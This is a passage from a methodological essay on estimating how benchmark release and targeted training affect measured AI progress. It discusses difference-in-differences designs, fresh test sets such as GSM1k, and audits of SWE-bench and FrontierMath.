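Without the release, the slope would have been about 2.5, so the release sped up progress by 4%, not the apparent 30%.

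If the unreleased tests are as noisy as the released benchmark and their errors are unrelated, the subtraction widens the 95% confidence interval, which runs from about −2.4 to 2.6 for the estimate of 0.1. The interval will be narrower if the same systems take both tests, because an unusually strong model raises both scores and the subtraction cancels the shared increase.

No published study appears to have applied this method to the release of many benchmarks. The closest econometric study, *How small is big enough?* (Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez, 2025), looks at influence on research. It covers 28,393 machine-learning papers from 2010 to 2022 that trained models on open datasets. Papers that used CIFAR-10, a 2009 collection of small labelled images, received more academic citations early on and still receive more patent citations. The study's interviews and survey suggest this is because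 CIFAR-10 was small enough to run on a personal computer and many people learned the field on it. But citations don't measure how well systems recognise images, and these papers may have been cited more because good researchers preferred CIFAR-10.

### Checking that both would have moved together

The estimate of 0.1 is right only if progress on the released benchmark would also have sped up by 0.5 without the release. This is called the parallel trends assumption. Stone, Schuler and colleagues (2025) note in *Choosing an analytic approach* that researchers can't test it directly, because they can't observe what would have happened if the released benchmark had stayed private. They can check whether scores on both benchmarks moved together before the release, which is another reason to run older systems on both.

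Passing that check is only weak reassurance. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) warn in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* that such checks often miss real differences, and that continuing the analysis only if the check is passed can itself add bias. With only four noisy systems before the release, as in the example, tests with true slopes of 2 and 3 log-odds a year could easily look parallel.

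Roth and colleagues also describe a more useful approach, which assumes that the trends diverge no more after the release than they ever did before it. If the gap between the two slopes had previously shifted by up to 0.3 from one year to the next, the release effect in the example would lie between −0.2 and 0.4. Allowing for noise would widen that range.

The estimate also depends on the scale used for scores. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) notes that trends can be parallel in logarithms but not in the original units, or the reverse. Suppose release has no effect, and scores on a released test and a comparison test both rise by 2 log-odds in a year, the released test from 10% and the comparison test from 80%. A comparison in percentage points would still find an 18-point release effect.

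Using log-odds doesn't fully solve this, because scores climb faster on some benchmarks than on others. Suppose AI progress in general speeds up by 25%. A test that was rising by 2.0 log-odds a year now rises by 2.5, while one that was rising by 2.4 now rises by 3.0. The slopes increase by 0.5 and 0.6, and the difference of 0.1 equals the "effect" in the example. Researchers should choose comparison tests that had a similar slope before the release, or compare percentage changes in slope.

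### Where to find comparison tests

A test with private questions but a public format makes a poor comparison group. Companies can still train on similar tasks, so the comparison captures mainly the effect of publishing the questions. This may still be a good way to run a benchmark. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) recommends keeping a benchmark's content (its questions, answers and scoring) private and making its design (what it is meant to measure, and the evidence that it does so) public, roughly as with the SAT, the American college admission test.

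A better comparison is a test that researchers keep entirely unpublished, including its format, for a year or two. Testing the leading models on it is difficult because, as Truong and colleagues point out, researchers have to send the questions to the company that runs the model, and the company may log them. Researchers could wait and test every model at the end, but companies may have withdrawn some of the older ones by then. Models with downloadable weights avoid both problems, since researchers can keep copies and run them privately, but they are usually some months behind the best models.

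Benchmarks that were published and then ignored are much easier to find. Ott and colleagues' survey suggests that there are hundreds. But they often lack scores, so someone would have to run models on them. They might also have been ignored because their tasks were far too hard for the systems of the time, while popular benchmarks attracted interest because of early progress. Comparing ignored benchmarks with popular ones also estimates the effect of attention after release, which isn't quite the same as the effect of release.

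### When the comparison tests benefit too

Difference-in-differences also assumes that the release has no effect on the comparison benchmarks. This is hard to believe for AI, because when a company improves its models on one coding benchmark, they usually improve on others too.

In the example, general progress might have added only 0.1 log-odds a year to both slopes, while the release added 0.5 on the released benchmark and 0.4 on the unreleased tests. The changes would again be 0.6 and 0.5, giving the same estimate of 0.1, although the true effect was five times as large. The method would have missed the gain that carried over to the unreleased tests, which is the kind that matters most to people worried about faster AI progress.

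Making the comparison tests less similar reduces this spillover, but it also makes parallel trends less likely. Work on a coding benchmark won't raise chemistry exam scores much, but progress in chemistry may speed up or slow down for unrelated reasons. Researchers could use several comparison groups, from very similar tests to very different ones. If the release caused gains that spread, the speed-up should be smaller on less similar tests. A general improvement in coding could produce the same pattern, though, so it would be weak evidence at best.

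Companies' private tests also affect how to interpret the estimate. If a developer already had a good internal test of the same ability, a small estimated effect may be correct, but it wouldn't apply to abilities that nobody was measuring. If the developer built the internal test in response to the release, work on that test could raise the comparison scores and hide part of the effect.

### Comparing parts of one benchmark, or older and newer datasets

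*Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2024) compares how language models perform on datasets released before and after developers collected the models' training data. It covers 12 models and 16 classification datasets, for tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. Of the 192 pairs of model and dataset, the dataset came out before the training data was collected in 136 and afterwards in 56. Models were significantly more likely to beat a simple baseline, always guessing the most common answer, on datasets released before their training data was collected.

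Because newer datasets might just be harder, Li and Flanigan removed tasks known to be difficult for language models and checked the rest with models trained specifically for each task. Those models' accuracy was almost unrelated to the dataset's release year (R² = 0.001).

One of their results is close to a difference-in-differences. Between two versions of GPT-3, davinci-001 and davinci-002, average performance rose on datasets from before 2021 and fell on newer ones. This is good evidence that the improvement was specific to certain tasks, but it isn't clear evidence about the effect of release. All nine older datasets dated from 2019 or earlier, and davinci-001's training data ran to October 2019, so most of the datasets were already public when OpenAI collected that data. OpenAI may instead have changed how it trained on such tasks between the two versions.

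The study also includes an example of how testing can spoil a comparison. Later GPT-3 versions did notably well on FOMC, a dataset of US central bank texts, even though it was released after their training data was collected. Li and Flanigan suggest that FOMC's creators had tested GPT-3 on it before publishing and that OpenAI may have used the data from those tests.

*Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a collection of 23,777 human-written puzzles, records when each puzzle went online. Six of the nine models it evaluates have stated training cutoffs before May 2026, so a drop in their scores on later puzzles could suggest that they had seen the earlier ones. However, the evaluation includes only 56 of the later puzzles, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points. The paper also notes that the later puzzles may differ in difficulty.

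### OpenGameEval

*OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes a small difference-in-differences analysis that deals with the difficulty problem. In its benchmark, AI agents build or change games in Roblox Studio, the software for making Roblox games. One task is to make every light in a school start switched on. Automatic checks inspect the edited scene and, for many tasks, a simulated play session.

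The team published its first main batch of tasks in October 2025 and a second in April 2026. It removed faulty tasks, leaving 46 from October and 38 from April. It has kept the October solutions private but published the April ones. Between May and July 2026, it gave each of 13 models 16 attempts at every task.

The October and April tasks differ in difficulty, so a gap between a model's two scores means little. Turkel and colleagues looked at how the gap changed from older models to newer ones:

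1. For each model, subtract the average success rate on the April tasks from the rate on the October tasks.
2. For each of nine pairs of an older and a newer model from the same family, subtract the older model's gap from the newer model's.
3. Average the results within each of the four families.

If an older model scored 48% on the October tasks and 42% on the April ones, its gap would be 6 points. If a newer model scored 55% and 47%, its gap would be 8 points, a change of +2. A positive change means newer models improved more on the October tasks, whose prompts and checks had been public for longer, while a negative change means they improved more on the April tasks, whose solutions are public.

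| Model family | Change in gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Claude | +0.7 |
| GPT | +2.9 |
| GLM | −1.6 |
| Gemini | −5.8 |
| Average | −1.0 (95% interval −6.9 to +5.0) |

Two families moved in each direction, and the interval includes zero. This is no evidence that longer exposure helped, but the test was too weak to rule out a meaningful effect. The interval allows an exposure effect nearly as large as the gain from an older model to a newer one, which was only about 6 points on the whole set for Claude, GPT and GLM models. With four families varying this much, the test could reliably detect only a true average of around 8 points or more. Turkel and colleagues calculate that even a simpler comparison of two models on all 84 tasks can typically detect only differences of at least 9.2 points.

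The number also warrants caution because longer exposure of the October prompts and publication of the April solutions push it in opposite directions, so two real effects could cancel out. In addition, two of the 13 models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, had little chance to learn from the published April solutions. According to *Puzzling-Bench*, their stated training cutoffs were no later than 30 April 2026, about two weeks after that batch came out.

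More data would make this a better test of the effect of exposure to particular tasks, but not of the effect of releasing the benchmark. Both batches use the same software and ask for similar work. If OpenGameEval had led a company to train its models on Roblox games, scores on both batches would probably have risen, and subtracting one change from the other would have removed the gain. To estimate the effect of release, researchers would need a comparison test outside the benchmark, perhaps for another game engine.

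### How much developers target each benchmark

Developers work much harder on some released benchmarks than on others, and an analysis that treats them all alike ignores that information. If targeting speeds progress, progress should speed up more after the release of benchmarks that developers target more. Medical researchers look for the same pattern when they compare several doses of a drug, and Roth and colleagues cite extensions of difference-in-differences that allow for different amounts of treatment.

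The simplest measure is yes or no. Ho and colleagues, for instance, counted a benchmark as optimized for if a leading company had ever publicly reported a score on it. A finer measure could use data from *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026), which recorded the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks it found, 63.2% were each highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in a single model release. Among the most common, the mathematics test AIME 2025 appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most common benchmark appeared in 16.0%.

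Baack and colleagues score each benchmark's popularity like this:

popularity = √(number of developers × number of model releases)

A benchmark that one company highlights in 16 releases scores 4, the same as a benchmark that four companies highlight once each. This scoring stops a company that releases many models from dominating the ranking.

The scores would make a reasonable first measure of dose, but they have several weaknesses. Companies choose which benchmarks to highlight after training, and they have good reason to choose those on which their models did well, so fast progress could cause a high dose rather than result from it. The dataset leaves out benchmarks that no developer highlighted, which are the natural zero dose. Baack and colleagues also note that companies probably test on more benchmarks than they highlight. OpenAI created ten of the benchmarks it highlighted, so it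 may well have started working on those abilities before the benchmarks were released.

Many benchmarks have only one user, which suggests another comparison. If benchmarks speed progress, then when only one company highlights a benchmark, its models should improve on it faster than rivals' models do, relative to how both improve on other tests. This comparison would control for general progress and most differences between benchmarks. It would still require the rivals' scores, and it would not rule out that the company highlighted the benchmark because it was already working on that ability for its customers.

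### Randomising the release date

The strongest feasible design would randomize each benchmark's release date. Benchmarks released early would then differ from those released late only by chance, which addresses both difficulty selection and the tendency to release benchmarks when a problem looks ready to be solved. *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* (Athey and Imbens, 2018) shows that with random adoption dates, difference-in-differences gives an unbiased estimate of a weighted average of the effects.

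An experiment could work as follows:

1. Write benchmarks for many different abilities, including some easy questions so that older systems can show a trend.
2. Pair benchmarks that have similar difficulty and similar slopes so far, but that test abilities different enough to limit spillover.
3. Toss a coin to decide which benchmark in each pair to release now. Keep the other secret, including its format, for 18 months.
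4. Test the same models on both, under terms that forbid companies to keep the questions.
5. Subtract the change in slope on the delayed benchmark from the change on the released one, and average over the pairs.

The comparison has to stop when the delayed benchmarks come out. Roth and colleagues call a comparison "forbidden" if it uses benchmarks that are already public as the comparison group for later releases. Suppose each release adds 0.3 log-odds to scores in its first year and another 0.7 in its second. Comparing a benchmark in its first year with one in its second would give an estimated effect of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, even though both releases raised scores.

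The table gives the rough number of benchmarks needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of each size. The calculations assume that each change in slope has a standard error of about 0.76, as in the invented example, and that true changes vary between benchmarks with a standard deviation of 0.5. Those for the last column also assume that half of the noise variance is common to both benchmarks in a pair, because the same models take both.

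| Effect (log-odds a year) | Speed-up from a pace of 2.0 | Benchmarks, no shared noise | Benchmarks, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 30 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 30% | 75 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 15% | 290 | 190 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 2,600 | 1,700 |

So an experiment with 50 to 75 benchmarks could detect a large effect, but no realistic experiment could detect the effect of 0.1 in the example. If each benchmark cost as much as the prizes for Humanity's Last Exam, 75 of them would cost $37.5 million, though much smaller tests would be enough.

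These numbers hold only if developers take up every benchmark. Suppose a release adds 0.6 when developers take up the benchmark and nothing when they ignore it. If they take up half, the average effect is 0.3, and the experiment needs 190 to 290 benchmarks instead of 50 to 75. A funder could get that many more cheaply by recruiting teams that already have benchmarks ready to publish and paying them to choose by coin flip whether to release now or wait. The teams would have to keep the delayed benchmarks secret, since a company that knew what was coming could start work before the release.

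## Testing systems on new questions of the same kind

Even a well-run experiment on release dates would measure only the effect on scores. To check whether a higher score reflects more ability, researchers can write new questions by the same method as the old ones, run the same systems on both sets and compare the results. Developers can't have trained or tuned a system on questions that didn't exist yet, so a system that had merely learned the old questions should do worse on the new ones.

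### Harder questions or fitting

A drop can have other causes, though. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split it into three parts:

old score − new score = fitting + difference in difficulty + chance

A system's scores on the old and new questions can differ because of fitting, difficulty and chance. Fitting is how much better the system does on the old questions than it would on others from the same source. The new questions differ in difficulty because nobody can exactly repeat the process that produced the old ones. Chance matters less as the number of questions grows, and with 10,000 it rarely changes a score by more than a percentage point.

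Researchers who test only one system can't separate fitting from difficulty. If they test many, they can look at the pattern. Harder questions lower every system's score and leave the ranking alone, while fitting mainly lowers the scores of the systems that developers tuned most. Here is an invented example with three systems:

| System | Old questions | New questions, if they are harder | New questions, if only C was fitted |
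|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| B | 75% | 67% | 75% |
| C | 90% | 86% | 70% |

When the questions are harder, every system loses 0.4 log-odds, which lowers A's score by ten percentage points but C's by only four. Harder questions alone would therefore produce a smaller drop for the best systems. When only C was fitted, only C loses points, and it falls behind B.

### Image recognition and Kaggle contests

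Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image collections that researchers had competed on for almost ten years. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 new photographs from the original source, the photo site Flickr, and paid online workers to pick out those that matched each label. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 images from the larger collection that the original images came from.

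Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the rankings hardly changed. On ImageNet, AlexNet, a model from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the best model tested fell slightly less, from 82.9% to 72.2%. If years of competition had mostly fitted models to the original test images, the newest models should have lost the most.

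Measured in log-odds, newer models lost slightly more than older ones on the new images. From AlexNet to the best model, scores rose by 1.32 log-odds on the old ImageNet images and 1.20 on the new ones, so about 9% of the progress didn't carry over. On CIFAR-10, 12% of the progress from an older method to the best model didn't carry over, which is within the margin of error. Fitting to the old images could explain these shortfalls, but so could a wider spread of difficulty among the new images.

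Small choices in building the test set mattered far more. Recht and colleagues recorded the share of workers who picked each image for its label, then made three versions of the new ImageNet set. Models scored about 12 points lower than on the original when the average share was 73%, 3 points lower when it was 85%, and 2 points higher when it was 93%. The images in all three versions were correctly labelled.

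They had tried to match this share to the original images, but they estimated it from small groups of workers, so the estimates were noisy. Selecting images on noisy estimates causes regression to the mean, so the new images were less clear-cut than they seemed. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) corrected for this bias and left only 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. Even if fitting to the benchmark caused all of the unexplained drop, that is a small amount for a decade of competition.

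Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, offers a cleaner test. It randomly splits each contest's test data in two, shows contestants their scores on one half during the contest and uses the other half to decide the winners. A random split makes the halves equally difficult on average, so any consistent gap between the scores should come from fitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues) compared the two scores across 120 contests, one of which had over 35,000 submissions. The scores nearly always matched closely, and even among the top submissions, fitting typically added less than one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions were contests with very small test sets or splits that weren't really random.

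These results are reassuring about the kind of fitting that happens when people repeatedly check their scores and keep whatever helps, but less so about language models. Kaggle contestants never saw the answers, while the answers to many language benchmarks are online. Roelofs and colleagues also suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against fitting, and many of today's benchmarks have only a few hundred.

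### School arithmetic

GSM8K is a 2021 set of word problems that need only basic arithmetic. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, for about $180,000. The researchers matched the new problems to the originals in number of steps and size of answers, and kept the new ones private.

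The new problems seem to match the old ones well. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Other people solved slightly more of the new problems than the old in 15 minutes. The researchers also found little difference between the two sets in the scores of two models trained before GSM8K existed, but one of them, GPT-2, scored below 1% on both, so its scores are almost no evidence about difficulty.

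The table shows some of the results. The last column shows results from a repeat of the test with worked examples from outside GSM8K and a slightly different answer format.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop (points) | Drop with the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd (a Mistral 7B variant) | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
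| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B RL | 18.7% | 21.7% | −3.1 | 6.4 |

Scores dropped most for small models with downloadable weights and almost not at all for the strongest models. Nearly every size and version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse, which is more convincing than a drop in any single model. Several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also did much worse on the new problems.

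Results for individual models are less reliable. DeepSeekMath's drop changed from −3.1 points (a gain) to 6.4 when the prompt changed, probably because the grader rejected most of its answers under the first prompt. The same amount of fitting, measured in log-odds, also lowers a strong model's score by fewer points. If GPT-4o had been fitted as heavily as Yi-6B-Chat, it would have lost only about 2.5 points rather than 8. The test could probably still have detected that drop, since the margin of error for GPT-4o was about 2 points.

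Leaked questions explain only part of the drops. Models that assigned GSM8K's text a higher probability, a sign that it was in their training data, tended to drop more, but the link was modest (a rank correlation of 0.36). Math-Shepherd's score dropped by 7 points, though there was little sign that it had been trained on the test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training may have taught it GSM8K's style of reasoning without including the problems. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training data but showed almost no drop.

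The leading developers may have filtered their data more carefully, or their models may have learned enough arithmetic that memorised answers no longer helped. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it would be odd for the company to have filtered the data for only that model.

### Problems sorted by date

Writing a fresh test set is expensive, but mathematics and programming contests produce new problems every year, so researchers can compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training data ends. LiveCodeBench (2024), which records when each programming problem came out, found that a DeepSeek coding model did much worse on one contest site's problems released after August 2023 than on earlier ones. MathArena (2025), which tests models on newly set mathematics contests, reported strong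 signs of contamination on the 2024 AIME, but the best models still did well on harder contests that had only just taken place.

Contest organisers don't try to match last year's difficulty for AI, and the contests are short. A year's AIME has 30 problems, so if a model's true score is 80% in both years, chance alone can produce a gap of up to about 20 points. Running the model many times on each problem reduces the noise in its answers, but not the noise from having only 30 problems. Researchers need to compare many models, or pool several contests, before they can attribute a drop in scores to fitting.

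### New kinds of instruction

A model trained on a benchmark's style of problem will also do well on new problems in that style, so a new test set that closely copies the old one can miss overfitting to the type of question. To detect it, researchers have to vary how they make the questions.

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) tests models on new instructions like those in IFEval, a benchmark of 25 kinds of instruction that a short program can check, such as a limit on the number of sentences. Many models, including some very small ones, score above 80% on IFEval. The new benchmark, IFBench, has 58 other kinds of instruction, and leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on it.

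Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit IFEval, but the drop in scores from IFEval to IFBench doesn't establish that by itself. They deliberately put difficult instructions in IFBench, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, so the added difficulty could explain much of the drop. A change in the models' ranking would be better evidence. A version of the open model Tülu 3 beat Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 6 points on IFEval and trailed it by 6 on IFBench, but IFBench has only 300 prompts, so that reversal could be chance.

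There is firmer evidence that IFEval changed what developers trained on. The technical report for the model Nemotron-4 340B describes making training data by combining artificial requests with instructions from IFEval's list. The model's developers could not have used that list before IFEval was released, although they might have written a similar one themselves.

The same study shows how narrow such training can be. A model trained on sentence limits and other numbers outside the test's range did worse than one trained on the test's own range. Training on a broader mix of instructions carried over much better. After training on IFEval's instructions plus 29 new kinds, a Tülu model rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, which contains none of these instructions. The gains were similar in log-odds, at 1.0 and 0.9. But the model's score on AlpacaEval, which rates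 general answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3, apparently because it prioritized the instructions over the task.

Developers can also fit a system to a benchmark without changing the model. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026), an automatic method rewrote the prompt for an agent working on tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. The agent's success rate rose from 62.5% to 70.8% on the tasks used for tuning. On a larger set that included new tasks, it scored 54.5%, below the original agent's 56.8%. The prompt had grown from 5 lines to 103 and appeared to contain details of particular tasks. The example is clear, but the statistical evidence is weak. The percentages are consistent with only 44 attempts on the larger set, in which case the two agents differed by one success. The researchers also work for a company that sells a competing method.

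### What audits found in coding benchmarks

Faulty questions can also stop a high score from measuring ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. One task's tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned.

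That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve those from the description alone, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which account for 6 points of its score. On one of them, GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that a later version of the software had added the setting that the tests required.

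OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about the tasks. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of some fixes or task descriptions, sometimes word for word. So leading models from three companies were contaminated, but the demonstration doesn't show how much this raised their scores. Releasing the benchmark may not have caused the contamination, because the tasks come from public software projects and the fixes were online before the benchmark existed.

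In that February 2026 post, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer test with longer tasks. By July it had audited that benchmark too and withdrawn the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Researchers working with AI agents counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers counted 249.

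The best score had already risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is above the ceiling of about 70% that would apply if no system could pass a broken task. The best model passed about 587 tasks, and by the engineers' count only 482 are sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. In about 69 of the broken tasks, the engineers gave the main fault as tests so lax that an incomplete fix can pass. That leaves at least 36 that the model passed despite other faults, such as overly strict tests or missing requirements. It may have guessed what the original programmers did, or remembered it. In February, OpenAI had found only rare and milder signs of memorisation on this benchmark, so guessing probably played a part.

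Scores above 70% on SWE-Bench Pro are therefore hard to interpret. Part of the late rise could reflect skill at predicting hidden tests, which is of little use to someone who wants working software. But broken tasks can't explain the whole climb from 23.3%. The climb amounts to about 417 more tasks solved, so even if all 249 broken tasks were among them, about 168, or 40%, were sound.

### Corrections to FrontierMath

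Even experts can badly underestimate such errors, as happened with FrontierMath. Epoch AI reviewed a sample of its problems a second time and estimated that about 1 in 20 needed correction. Later, it assumed an error rate of 10%, which it considered conservative, and concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach for current models. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Many of the problems that had seemed out of reach may simply have had wrong answers.

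*FrontierMath v2* (2026), by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that the corrections raised scores for all models and left the rankings mostly unchanged. This is what one would expect if the errors had made the benchmark harder for every model. It suggests that the old version was still usable for ranking models but understated their progress.

FrontierMath also has a small built-in check for fitting. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns 300 of the problems and has access to the solutions for all but a holdout set of 50. Comparing an OpenAI model's scores on the 50 and the other 250 could help show whether access to the solutions had raised its score. But for a model that solves half the problems, the difference would have a margin of error of about 15 points, so the check could detect only a large effect.

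### How much of the progress was specific to a benchmark

On this evidence, the gains from fitting to particular questions have usually been small compared with total progress. Fitting added a few points at most for image classifiers, under one point in typical Kaggle contests, and up to 8 points for some small language models. Developers of small open models seem the most prone to it, perhaps because they get noticed mainly through leaderboards.

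For the leading companies, the GSM1k results suggest that almost all the progress on GSM8K was real. Between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, scores rose by 1.45 log-odds on the GSM8K problems and 1.47 on the new GSM1k problems. The margin of error is about 0.4, so up to a quarter of the gain could still have come from fitting to the benchmark. These models also predate most of the spending on reinforcement learning environments, and the SWE-bench findings show that leading developers' scores can also be inflated when solutions are public.

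None of this settles whether releasing a benchmark speeds up progress. Suppose GSM8K's release led a company to buy thousands of similar problems for training, and its model's score rose from 75% to 85% on old and new problems alike. A fresh test set would show no gap between the two, even though the release had added ten points. There would also be no gap if the gain had come from a larger model that the company was building anyway, but then the release would have added nothing. GPT-4o's 92.9% on problems it had never seen is good evidence that it can do school arithmetic, but it doesn't show whether GSM8K prompted OpenAI to train for it.

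## Experiments that train models toward a benchmark

To measure the effect of training for a benchmark, researchers have to train some models for it themselves and compare them with similar models that did not get that training.

### Training on the test task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) defines "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a benchmark's tasks during training, except training on the test questions themselves, which is contamination. For example, the developers of the Qwen models added instructions and answers to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The StableLM 2 team rewrote some of its training text as questions and answers. The Gemma and Llama 3 teams chose their mix of training data partly based on which mixes gave the best benchmark scores.

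Developers' technical reports began to mention such practices in late 2023, so the researchers compared models from before and after November 2023. They tested 56 base models, which are models that have been through pretraining only, on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and GSM8K (school arithmetic). The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. Newer models often use more computing power, so the researchers controlled for it with this regression:

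accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N

Here r is the score from guessing, and C is the computing power used in pretraining, estimated as 6 × the number of parameters × the number of words or word fragments in the training text. Below the threshold c, a model can only guess, and above it, accuracy rises with log C at rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power.

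The researchers then gave every model the same extra training. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. If newer models were ahead only because they had already trained on more questions of this kind, giving every model the same extra training should remove their lead.

| Comparison | Gap before equal training (points) | Gap after (points) |
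|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older models, GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without task training, MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with and without task training, GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer and older models, ARC Challenge as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| Newer and older models, HellaSwag as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

None of the gaps in the last column is statistically significant. The third and fourth rows come from an experiment that used only older models. Copies of those models trained on the task data gained a lead about as large as the one newer models had.

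The last two rows come from changing the test instead of the models. On HellaSwag and ARC Challenge (a set of school science questions, unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles), testers usually don't show a model the answer options. They check which option the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer and older models scored about the same in that format. When the researchers listed the options as A to D, as MMLU does, newer models scored 11 to 12 points higher than older ones on the same questions. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so leaked questions are unlikely to explain the gap.

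### Practice for the test or a real ability

These results could mean that newer models had merely learned how to take the tests. They could also mean that task training draws out an ability that people want, in which case the higher scores are real progress. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. Those runners were faster in Mexico City but would not necessarily have been faster at sea level.

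The evidence suggests that newer models did better on MMLU because of test-taking skill. When the researchers tested MMLU without listing the answer options, the newer models' lead fell to 0.8 points and was no longer significant. Newer models apparently knew no more than older ones trained with the same computing power, but were better at picking a letter from a list, a skill with little use outside exams.

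The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because training on 600,000 mathematics problems could teach an older model arithmetic that it didn't know. The equal scores afterwards could therefore mean that newer models started out better at arithmetic and the older ones caught up during the experiment. The comparison also assumes that the extra training was enough to cancel any head start, and that training added at the end has the same effect as task data mixed into pretraining. The researchers have some evidence for the second assumption. A classifier given only computing power and GSM8K accuracy could tell newer models from older ones 74% of the time, but could tell them from older models with task training only 52.5% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

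*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) uses a training method that teaches much less new mathematics. A model first trains on a single solved example. It then trains on the benchmark's questions without seeing the answers, and training rewards it for giving the answer it gives most often to each question. In one test, a Llama base model with 3 billion parameters went from 0.6% to 40.5% on MATH-500. The model must already have had most of that ability but had not been producing usable answers.

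Wang and Heckel applied the same practice to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other researchers had trained further for reasoning. This almost eliminated those versions' lead over the base model, which had averaged 27 points in earlier papers. Those papers may have tested the models differently, which could explain part of the drop. Practising on the test questions could also cause overfitting, but when they had models practise on only half of MATH-500, the models scored nearly the same on both halves.

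One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its lead over the base model even after both had equal practice. It had been trained on a much stronger model's written solutions. So training aimed at reasoning tests can add ability as well as reveal ability that a model already has.

The choice of practice data also has a large effect on scores. Wang and Heckel trained a smaller Qwen model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four public collections, and its MATH-500 scores differed by more than 16 points. Equalizing models by training them on solved examples, as in the GSM8K experiment, could therefore give different results with different examples.

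If practice mostly brings out what a model can already do, models should rank similarly on different tests once they have all practised for each one. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, checked this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks, training every model on each benchmark's own practice set before testing it. Average agreement between pairs of benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76, where 1 means identical rankings. After training, one factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. This fits the idea that models differ mainly in general ability and in how much they have practised for each test. But the models had at most 14 billion parameters and most of the benchmarks were multiple choice, so the pattern might not hold for large models trained to do software tasks that take hours.

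### Why this measures targeting and not release

MMLU came out in 2020 and GSM8K in 2021, years before the November 2023 cutoff. Nearly all the older models also came out after both benchmarks, so developers of older and newer models alike could have targeted them. The comparison therefore measures how much targeting raises scores, not the effect of releasing a benchmark.

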